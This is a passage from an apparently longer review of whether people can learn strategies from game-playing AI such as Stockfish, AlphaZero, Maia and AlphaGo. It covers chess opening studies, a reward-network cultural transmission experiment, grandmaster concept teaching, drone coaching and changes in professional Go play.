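An amateur who had to find the only sound move among ten, four times in a row, would succeed about 15 percent of the time, and a tournament player about 71 percent. Stockfish values a solved win at around 200 pawns, so according to Barthelemy's formula even a beginner would never throw one away. The success rates come from nearly empty boards, and the amateurs had little time, so the exact rates may not apply to a middlegame. A player still has good reason to count the moves that keep the advantage at each step, as well as looking at the gap.

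Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) propose a complexity index based on this principle in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. The index rates an opening as more complex if the opening often leaves only one move within 50 centipawns of the best and if the second-best move is much worse. This is nearly the reverse of Barthelemy's measure. Flick, Jensen and colleagues have not yet tested their index.

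Park's 71 lopsided positions also fit the idea that a shortage of good moves causes trouble. In these positions, the engine's preference among its top four moves was more concentrated on one move (lower entropy) than in the other positions. The gap between the best and second-best moves did not distinguish the two groups. The difference in entropy was modest, and some of the lopsided positions were quiet, with no apparent tactics. The evidence about difficulty is also only indirect, because a position that was equally hard for both sides would not produce lopsided results.

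### One engine move, then ordinary play

To find out how much cheaters gain, Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a few engine moves help a player who has to follow them up alone. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other. A helper at Stockfish's maximum setting of 3190 chose a few of White's moves, and White played the rest without help. Keren ran a million games for each kind of help.

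| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, when it brings a large immediate gain | 0.656 |
| One move, timed for its effect on the final result | 0.705 |
| Two moves, timed for their effect on the final result | 0.822 |

Five random moves added about 0.014 each. A single well-timed move added 0.19, about as much as 140 rating points would. A second well-timed move added another 0.12.

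To decide when to step in, the helper compared two continuations of the same game. In one, White played the strong move and both sides then played at the 1500 level to the end. In the other, White played its own move and the game continued in the same way. The helper stepped in only when the estimated difference in the final score was at least as large as the difference it could expect from waiting. This worked better than stepping in as soon as the immediate gain passed a fixed threshold, though part of the improvement probably came from better timing.

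These results suggest that isolated engine moves can be useful, since a player who was no stronger than before kept enough of the advantage to win many more games. They are weaker evidence about strange moves. The helper intervened where White's own move was likely to be much worse, so many of its moves may have only prevented an ordinary blunder. Keren did not separate those from moves that a human expert would find surprising. The method also favoured moves whose benefits a 1500-level player could keep, so it would tend to exclude a brilliant sacrifice that only the helper could follow up. A learner who copies engine moves without knowing which moments matter is closer to the random condition, where one move gave no benefit.

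No humans received help in the experiment, but Keren compared how well humans and the weakened engine, both rated about 1500, used an existing advantage. When the engine's calibrated estimate at move 30 was 0.75 for White, the engine went on to score 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Across all the positions compared, humans scored about 0.08 less than the engine. Subtracting that from the result for one well-timed move leaves about 0.63, still well above the score without help.

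### Do opening rankings hold at lower strengths?

Copying an opening is easy because a player can memorise the first move and reach the position in every game. Flick and colleagues tested whether the openings that score best for an engine change with its strength. In their main study, Stockfish played itself 17,400 times at nominal ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500. They started each game with one of ten first moves for White or one of ten replies to 1.e4 for Black, and ran 290 games for each opening at each rating.

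The best-scoring first move changed with the strength setting. For White, 1.e4 scored best at the lowest setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest. For Black, 1...e5 scored best at the lowest setting and 1...c5 at the other two. But two of these moves led by only a single game, and the statistical tests found no reliable sign that the differences between openings depended on strength, so the results don't support recommending 1.e4 to beginners and 1.Nf3 to experts.

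The study had too few games to settle the question. In simulations where the openings' true winning chances had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the opening that came first after 290 games was the best one only 44 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent took about 5,000 games per opening. The main test would also have missed a 12-point change in a single opening more than half the time. The changes at the top of the table are therefore poor evidence that the best opening differs between levels, but the study does not show that it is the same at every level.

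Later experiments also gave little support for choosing moves from a leaderboard. One used nearly 7,000 games to select Black's best replies against opponents of two strengths, then tested those replies in new games. The selected replies scored three to four points lower than letting the engine choose freely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another experiment tested 18 longer opening sequences. Two pairs of related variations differed by more than 13 points, but again there was no reliable evidence that the differences depended on the opponent's strength.

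Flick and colleagues advise caution about people adopting an engine's favourite openings, an idea they say is untested. An opening that works for the engine may be unfamiliar to the learner, or so popular that human opponents know how to answer it. The engine's strength settings also aren't equivalent to human ratings. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest setting, while the supposedly stronger 2500 setting scored only 93.9 percent against the same opponent. A proper test would assign openings at random to human players and compare their results.

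### Letting a human-like engine take over

Keren's comparison of two continuations can be adapted to a single move a learner is thinking of copying. The player who takes over after the move should make human-like mistakes, which a weakened Stockfish does not. Maia or one of its newer versions would be a better choice. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia as a family of programs that predict the moves of people at a given rating, and *Chessformer* (2026) describes the newer versions.

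1. The learner writes down the move they would have played before looking at the engine's choice. They then let the engine search for long enough that its evaluation settles. When Barthelemy evaluated the 960 starting positions of Chess960, the highest score was 5.89 pawns in a shallow search and 0.81 in a much deeper one.
2. The learner sets up two positions, one after the engine's move and one after their own.
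3. A human-like engine at the learner's rating plays both sides from each position to the end of the game, several hundred times. It should pick moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, because always picking the likeliest move would produce the same game every time.
4. The learner compares the average scores, counting a draw as half a win.
5. The learner repeats the games with a strong engine as the opponent. If the move scores well only against the human-like opponent, it depends on that opponent's mistakes.

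A move that depends on the opponent's mistakes can still be a good one. Anderson and colleagues point out that if two moves both draw with best play, the one that gives the opponent more ways to go wrong is the better practical choice. But the learner should know that this is why to play it.

Suppose the engine rates its sacrifice at 150 centipawns and the learner's quiet move at 60. In 1,000 games from the position after each move, the sacrifice scores 48 percent and the quiet move 57. With that many games, the difference is uncertain by about four points either way, so the quiet move is very probably better for a player of this strength. With only 100 games from each position, the uncertainty would be about 14 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

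The lost games can show whether the sacrifice is worth learning anyway. The learner checks them with the strong engine to find where the advantage disappeared. If most of the losses began with the same missed move, the learner can memorise that move, play it on the board and let the human-like engine continue from there. If the score then rises above 57 percent, a person can make the sacrifice work by learning that one move. If the losses began in twenty different places, the sacrifice probably requires the engine's calculation.

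Maia also estimates the chance of winning, so the learner can make a quicker but rougher check by comparing its estimates for the two positions without playing any games. But a surprising engine move may lead to positions that few people reach, where both the estimates and the predicted moves are likely to be less reliable.

Human-like engines are imperfect substitutes for human players, even in familiar positions. *Otter* (2026) reports that, in Lichess games, Maia 2 predicts the move a person played about 53 percent of the time and Otter, a newer program, about 55 percent. The test can still be useful, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves too. It matters more whether the program makes serious mistakes as often as the learner would, and in the same kinds of position. Testing is harder for strong players, because *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3's rating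 setting is unreliable above 2600.

Rating also doesn't fully describe a player. Anderson and colleagues found several common endgames in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A learner who knows the type of position well may do better than the program. So may one who has studied why the engine played the move, because the program continues like a typical player who hasn't studied it.

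## Testing whether people can learn an agent's strategy

To find out whether studying an agent's strategy helps people, researchers have to teach it to them and then test them on new situations. Two groups have done this. One taught a simple rule to hundreds of members of the public, and the other taught complicated chess plans to four of the world's best players.

### Ten moves through a reward network

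Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, designed a task in which the best strategy looks bad at first. A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Every link adds or subtracts points, and the player sees only the links that lead out of nodes they have already visited.

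The nodes belong to four hidden levels. Links within the lowest level pay up to 200 points. Links that pay 400 exist only on the highest level, and reaching it takes at least three moves that lose 50 points each. The best possible totals are therefore:

Avoiding every loss: 10 × 200 = 2,000

Taking three losses first: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A player who reaches the top level can waste one of the seven remaining moves on a link worth nothing and still finish with 2,250 points, more than they would have earned without climbing. If they waste two moves, they finish with 1,850 points, which is less than they would have earned without climbing.

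The agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates from the cliff-walking example with a neural network. Each agent played 20,000 practice games on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. The agents first learned to avoid losses and only later learned that accepting them led to a higher total reward.

People had about the same time but managed only six networks, and they explored them differently. Across all the practice runs, 58 percent of people's routes contained no losses, compared with under 2 percent of random routes. Only 8 percent of people's routes contained exactly three losses, compared with 24 percent of random ones. One person who practised on six networks wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". People in this group avoided losses more as they went on, so more practice of this kind would probably not have led them to the strategy.

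Brinkmann and colleagues then tested whether the strategy would spread. They recruited 1,155 people online and put them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, agents took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all later generations were human.

From the second generation on, each person practised alone on two networks and then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation. They chose one to learn from, knowing that some might be machines but not which ones. They watched that player solve a network, repeated the moves and then tried the same network alone. After doing this with four networks, they solved four new ones, and their solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

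### How far the strategy spread

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the strategy unaided, and four others then learned it. In the mixed populations, people kept the strategy to the end in nine of 15 cases and lost it in the other six.

Overall, 86.7 percent of learners chose the highest-scoring player on offer, which led many of them to the agents. In the first generation of learners, 90 percent chose an agent. By the last generation, everyone in the mixed populations was linked to an agent through a chain of teachers.

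Many people also understood the strategy. In each generation that learned from others, about 30 to 50 percent of people in the mixed populations could state it in writing, compared with fewer than 3 percent before watching a demonstration. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so people worked out the strategy from the moves alone.

The count of nine out of 15 overstates how secure the strategy was, and the average scores are less impressive. A population counted as keeping the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points in every generation, so one good player per generation was enough.

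| Generation | Human-only populations | Mixed populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (first to learn from others) | 1,482 | 1,887 | 405 |
| Fifth (last) | 1,586 | 1,815 | 229 |

The mixed populations' averages stayed below 2,000, the most that a player who avoids losses can score, so many people were not carrying out the strategy fully. The advantage also shrank by almost half in three generations, because the human-only populations improved and the mixed ones got worse. Five generations are too few to tell what would have happened to the advantage in the long run.

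### Hard to find, easy to learn and visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that an agent's strategy can change how people solve a problem if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

The researchers adjusted the task until it met all three. They ran ten rounds of pilot studies, mostly with groups of 10 or 20 people. In the earliest version, people who saw the strategy could not repeat it. With written instructions, only four out of ten could. A simpler version was too easy, and some people found the strategy without help. In the last round, nine out of 20 people copied it without error.

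These failures are as useful as the final result to anyone deciding whether to copy an agent. People struggled when the strategy required them to count carefully and take an exact number of large losses. They did better when the same basic idea let them take a loss whenever one was available. The researchers had also removed the roughly 9 percent of networks in which chasing losses did worse than taking the largest immediate reward, after such networks had confused people in a pilot. In most real games, a good sacrifice sometimes fails, which makes its value harder to see.

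The researchers used a computer simulation to vary the conditions one at a time, because doing this with people would have taken far too many participants. They simulated 20 generations of 20 players. Each simulated person made ten attempts to find a strategy, and only about one attempt in 100 went towards the better one. The most capable machines made 100,000 attempts, divided equally between the strategies.

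If one attempt in 1,000 at the better strategy succeeds, a simulated person on these settings has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of 400 simulated people finds it is about 4 percent. A machine that makes 50,000 such attempts is practically certain to succeed.

The strategy died out in the simulation when it was hard to pass on, no matter how thoroughly the machines had explored. It also died out more easily when people were bad at picking the best teacher or when luck made the scores less reliable.

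A simpler calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the choice of teacher matters so much. Suppose a learner has a 50 percent chance of picking up the strategy from someone who uses it. If learners chose teachers at random, the share of people using it would halve in each generation. If every learner could compare five people and always chose a user if there was one among them, the share in a large population would settle at about 48 percent. Even with that way of choosing, the strategy would disappear if the chance of learning it were below 20 percent. In a group of eight, it can also disappear by chance, which may explain some of the six losses.

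The simulation takes the chance of learning a strategy as an input, so it cannot predict whether people can learn a particular one. A player who watches an agent still has to try the strategy to find out.

The experiment left out much of what makes agents' tactics dangerous to copy. Clicking a link always did what the player intended, and a player who made a mistake could lose only points and part of a bonus that averaged £0.70. The results show that people can overcome their aversion to early losses, but not that they can copy actions with a small margin for error. GT Sophy's skid was hard to discover and visibly fast, but Emily Jones did not think she could reproduce it reliably.

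### Extracting chess ideas from AlphaZero

The rule in the reward networks can be stated in one sentence. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach ideas that nobody had put into words. They first had to find these ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network.

The network converts a chess position into lists of numbers, one for each layer. The researchers concentrated on late layers, where each list contains 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector, which here is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

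To find such vectors, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered in its search. For each concept, they looked for a non-zero vector v that does the following:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. The concept must score at least as high in the preferred line as in the rejected line at every step. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so that the concept depends on as few numbers as possible.

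The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Ideas that only the stronger version used were more likely to be advanced. The search produced many vectors, but most were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that fit the concept, then tested it on new ones. Before this training, the earlier version had agreed with the finished one on the best move less than 20 percent of the time. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

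A concept passed the novelty filter if the researchers could rebuild its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. The filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in 100 candidates passed both filters.

A concept that passes can still be too hard for people, because the student was an earlier version of the same program. Other chess networks may also store ideas in less recognisable ways. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network of grandmaster strength in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deep layers. They did not test whether people could learn from the network.

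### Four grandmasters before and after

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the human test, according to the acknowledgements in the preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test.

In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in each position without help. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

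| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved, but 12 puzzles are very few. A player who continued to solve one in three puzzles on average would still solve at least two more the second time in about a quarter of such tests. Only the first grandmaster's improvement is hard to attribute to luck. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about 2 percent of the time.

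Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but if each concept counts as one observation, the mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The true average gain could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

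The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think it less likely in players who routinely search for hidden ideas. They could have tested for this effect by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they had trained the student program on random positions.

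The study will be difficult to repeat because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy. The reward-network experiment is much easier to repeat because its data and code are public.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the puzzles shows how much can depend on the follow-up. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so the only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

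Four moves later, in one of the lines that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen (9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together). White wins nothing back immediately and continues developing pieces. White stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable. White is lost if the pawn is not there, so a player who remembered the sacrifice but forgot the preparation would lose the game.

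The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player described one of AlphaZero's ideas in another of these positions as "not natural".

Results for a second concept show that the puzzle score cannot distinguish a player who knows the whole plan from one who has found only the first move. Before any teaching, a grandmaster received credit for finding AlphaZero's first move, an advance of the g-pawn. But the player had missed the queen move that followed in AlphaZero's calculations and said of it, "it didn't occur to me". In the final test on the same concept, this grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that seemed to keep Black a pawn ahead.

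It can also mark a sensible choice as a mistake. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another. The 2023 preprint points out that people sometimes choose a slightly worse move because it makes later mistakes less likely, whereas AlphaZero assumes perfect play and has no reason to save time or energy.

### What the two experiments could detect

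A person who copies an agent may be less precise, not know how to follow up, suffer more from a failure, or have to obey a rule that the agent's reward left out. Neither experiment could test for all four problems.

| | Reward networks | AlphaZero concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | To accept losses on the way to larger gains | Unnamed plans, from examples |
| Measure of success | Points, moves that match the agents', written descriptions | First move that matches AlphaZero's |
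| Lack of precision | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Unknown follow-up | Detectable, because all ten moves counted | Only in the players' comments |
| Costlier failure | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Rule missing from the reward | Not detectable, because people and agents had the same rules | Not detectable from the scores |

The follow-up was easy in the reward networks because a player who reached the top level could go back and forth between two nodes. The follow-up is the main difficulty in chess, where the researchers measured it least.

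A coach can run a better version of the chess test on a smaller scale. The coach tests a player on unfamiliar positions, teaches the idea through examples and then tests the player on new positions. The strange move should be wrong in some of the new positions, so that the player can't succeed just by looking for strange moves. The player should also play each position out against a strong opponent, to test whether they can follow up the move. One such test gives little evidence about one player, though. The coach would need about 75 puzzles before the teaching and 75 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement as large as the grandmasters' combined one, from 25 to 47 percent.

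### Learning physical skills from an agent

Precision matters far more in flying and driving, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can teach those too. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, coached 33 people in a drone-racing simulator. They first trained an expert agent to fly through a series of gates, each with an opening one metre square. During practice, the simulator mixed the expert's commands with the learner's:

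command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

When λ is 1 the expert flies the drone, and when it is 0 the learner does. A second agent, the coach, adjusted λ from moment to moment. The researchers rewarded the coach for improving a simulated learner's skill, which gave it an incentive to step back and let people make mistakes. They compared it with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule and with a copilot that stepped in only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course.

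Each group had 11 people, who practised for 15 laps, or about 40 minutes. They flew two test laps before training and two after.

| Source of help | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coach | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% | −2.00 |
| Copilot | −6.2% | −1.11 |

The study counted collisions and gates that a learner took too long to reach as failures, so it could detect a lack of precision. The people with the adaptive coach clearly improved, but the coach may not have been the reason, since differences as large as those between the groups would arise by chance roughly 9 to 16 percent of the time. The study also had no group that practised without help, and 40 minutes of unaided practice would presumably have made beginners faster.

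The skill was also easier to copy than a champion agent's would be. During training, Wang and colleagues had penalised the expert agent for speeds, tilts and turns that beginners could not follow. The learners controlled only roll and yaw, while the expert handled thrust and pitch. The study shows that people can improve with help from an agent that flies within human limits, but it does not test whether they can learn a manoeuvre with almost no room for error.

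The copilot's weak result, if it holds up in a larger study, would be a reason to be wary of practising with too much help. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) quotes Thomas Eisenmann, who co-led the reward-network study, as saying that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills if they can understand them. His participants had to solve new networks alone after watching the demonstrations, whereas a driver who gets round a corner only while a program corrects the steering has not yet shown that they can do it unaided.

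Watching an agent may help as well. The dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people new to track driving rode in a simulator while a reinforcement-learning agent drove Thunderhill Raceway in California. Ten only watched. The others also heard or saw where the car should go, and some heard why. Everyone drove the track before and after the ride, and the main measure was their average distance from the agent's line.

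That measure shows whether people adopted the agent's line, which lap times alone cannot show. The dissertation concludes that this kind of coaching is promising and recommends keeping explanations short to avoid overloading the learner. But the explanations came from human instructors, who already taught the principles behind such a line, so the drivers were learning established technique through a new form of coaching.

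*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) compares shared control with unassisted practice on a simulated version of the same raceway, a comparison the drone study lacked. However, its expert is based on a human driver's demonstration, so it tests the teaching method and not whether people can learn a tactic that an agent invented.

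## What Go, chess and poker players took from the machines

Schut and colleagues taught four grandmasters using two or three dozen puzzles each. Professional Go, chess and poker players, by contrast, have studied machines for years, choosing for themselves what to learn and with their own prize money at stake. Millions of Go and chess games are also on record, so researchers can check how their play changed.

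### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. On 10 March 2016, in the second game of a match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually answers by extending along the edge underneath it, which gains territory there but lets the player who made the shoulder hit become stronger in the centre.

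A shoulder hit gives away more territory the further it is from the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver recalls that Go players learn from a very young age to play it only on the third or fourth line. When AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human professional would choose the move about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver largely credits the pattern that the stone helped form in the middle of the board.

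Professionals were trying early moves on the fifth line within months of AlphaGo playing one, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026). Silver, who helped build both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, says that the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge and that top players also use corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero invented. Neither he nor the paper gives figures for how often people play these moves. The fifth-line move is easy to copy, but it is hard to judge when strength in the centre will be worth more than the territory given away.

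### Better moves and earlier new ones

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed as a whole. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. In every position they had KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, choose its own move. They then scored the human's move:

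quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

KataGo estimates the chance of winning, in percent, after the player's move and after its own choice of move. The player's move scores 100 minus the difference, so a move that leaves a 49 percent chance when KataGo's would have left 52 scores 97.

Average quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the database. The table compares these new moves with all the others. Zero is the quality of the other moves before AlphaGo.

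| | Before | After | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains simply add up, they total about 18 percentage points of winning chances by move 60. Professionals mostly play one another, so the typical player did not win more often.

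New moves improved the most after AlphaGo, but they were still slightly worse than other moves. The gap shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09.

New moves also began to come earlier in the game, even though they should come later as a database grows and fewer sequences remain untried. Shin and colleagues caution that they have not shown whether trying new moves caused the improvement. Players may have improved for another reason and then felt freer to experiment.

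### Larger changes in the past

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", but the historical record supports a milder one.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The year-to-year change in how often players chose each pair of opening moves spiked in 2018 but soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Players had changed their openings far more in the early twentieth century, when young professionals abandoned centuries-old patterns. Beheim also mapped sampled games by the similarity of their first 50 moves. Some existing clusters of openings grew slightly after AlphaGo,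 but no new ones formed.

The self-taught programs rediscovered human openings, which Beheim takes as evidence that generations of players had already found many of the good ones. He suggests that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but not necessarily to players in 2016.

Beheim and Shin can both be right because Beheim measured the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues counted new moves later in the game as well. Players have used only 256 combinations of first two moves, and eight of those account for 90 percent of the games. If a professional starts as in 2010 but plays an unfamiliar corner move on move 8, Shin and colleagues would count a new move, while Beheim's measure would not change. More than half of Shin's new moves came before move 10.

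A move's popularity doesn't prove that it is good, either. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a fairly common eighth move in 1996. Professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable win rate. Players could also abandon a move because a program rates it poorly, without understanding why.

### Memorised openings and later judgement

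Go professionals may have improved their openings just by memorising what the programs played. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, supports this to some extent. After 2016, players chose the program's preferred move much more often in the first 50 moves. The increase was much smaller later in the game, where positions vary too much for players to copy the program's moves.

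Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 60. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was not in the database, but quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had left KataGo's preferred line. These had improved too.
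- They kept only the new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole games, but they are weaker at ruling out that players memorised parts of the board. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner and can use them whatever happens in the other three. In Beheim's data, a game from 1916 and one from 2017 contain the same five-move sequence, starting on move 8 in one and move 10 in the other. A position on move 25 can therefore be new as a whole even though the player has memorised the best move in one corner.

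Evidence from later in the game would be more convincing. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how many connected, unsettled fights players keep on the board. The researchers treat a position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. Two of these have a strong link if they are close together and an extra stone placed at random tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will control each. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If four groups form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If each of the four has such a link to all the others, the tension is 3, and a move in one place can affect the whole board.

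In professional games with long time limits, tension over the first 200 moves was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has stayed high since, close to the level of a strong program playing itself. Stronger players generally have less tension in their games than weaker ones, and beginners create a lot by starting small fights everywhere. Better play in the traditional sense therefore does not explain the rise.

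The change began in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were still much weaker than professionals in 2008, so other causes seem at least as likely. The peak after 2016 fits AlphaGo's influence better.

Professionals may have adopted the complicated positions without the programs' ability to handle them. In evenly balanced games, the professionals' error rate rises steadily through the late middlegame as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. An ordinary player who copies the modern professional style would probably find those positions even harder.

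### AlphaZero's pawns

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so chess players learned from its published games and from programs that used similar methods. The first important one was Leela Chess Zero, a free program launched in 2018. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*, Doknjas (2022) writes that these programs may have popularised the advance of the rook's pawn more than any other idea. White pushes the pawn on the h-file to h6, or Black pushes it to h3, where it takes squares away from the enemy king. Players already knew the idea, but the newer programs rate it much more highly than the older ones did.

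The newer programs are also readier to give up a pawn for active pieces, even if they cannot win it back soon. Alexander Grischuk used both ideas against Hikaru Nakamura in Moscow in 2019, in a game that Doknjas, in *The AI Revolution in Chess*, analyses in detail. Nakamura had taken a pawn on move 10. Older programs liked his position because of that extra pawn. After 21 moves, the board looked like this, with White's pieces in capitals and N for a knight:

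```
8   r  n  r  ·  ·  ·  k  ·
7   ·  ·  ·  ·  b  p  p  p
6   b  ·  p  ·  p  ·  ·  ·
5   p  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  q
4   P  p  ·  N  B  ·  ·  ·
3   ·  ·  ·  ·  N  ·  P  ·
2   ·  P  Q  ·  P  P  ·  P
1   ·  ·  R  R  ·  ·  K  ·
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White has no quick way to break through. Grischuk improved his position slowly:

- **22 Kg2 Ra7 23 h4 g6 24 f4 Qh6.** The two advancing pawns take squares away from Black's queen, which has to stay at the edge.
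- **25 Nb3 Kh8.** Both players go wrong. Doknjas prefers 25 Ng4 for White, and says Black could then have reached a satisfactory position with 25...c5.
- **26 Bd3 Bb7 27 Nc4 c5+ 28 Be4 Ba6 29 Nbxa5.** White wins the pawn back, 19 moves after losing it.
- **29...Qf8 30 Bf3 Rd8 31 h5 Bf6 32 Rxd8 Qxd8 33 Rd1 Rd7 34 Rxd7 Nxd7 35 h6.** The rook's pawn now controls g7, next to Black's king.
- **35...Nb6 36 Ne5 Bxe5 37 Nc6.** The knight attacks the queen and a bishop at once, and White goes on to win the endgame.

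Doknjas thinks that Grischuk most likely prepared 22 Kg2 with one of the newer programs. Grischuk made an inaccurate move three moves later but still won, partly because Nakamura missed the best reply. White's plan did not depend on a single exact sequence, which makes it easier for a person to use than a sacrifice that fails after one wrong move. This is only one game, and Doknjas chose it because it illustrates the idea well.

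Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play in 2019. That year, playing Black against Ding Liren, he faced the same opening and gave up a pawn himself for quick development. He had prepared the idea for his 2018 world championship match but had not used it. Ding did not find the most challenging reply during the game, and Carlsen won. Boris Gelfand later found a stronger answer for White, pushing the rook's pawn. Someone who copies Carlsen's sacrifice today would face opponents who have had years to study that reply.

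Doknjas also describes a line against the Grünfeld Defence in which White uses a rook's pawn to attack the bishop beside Black's king. The line became much more popular from 2019, when top players were using the new programs widely. His evidence comes from selected games by elite players, so it shows that they used these ideas, but not how often they used them or how often the ideas failed. Beheim cites two studies that suggest chess openings have changed only gradually in recent years.

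### More draws at the same rating

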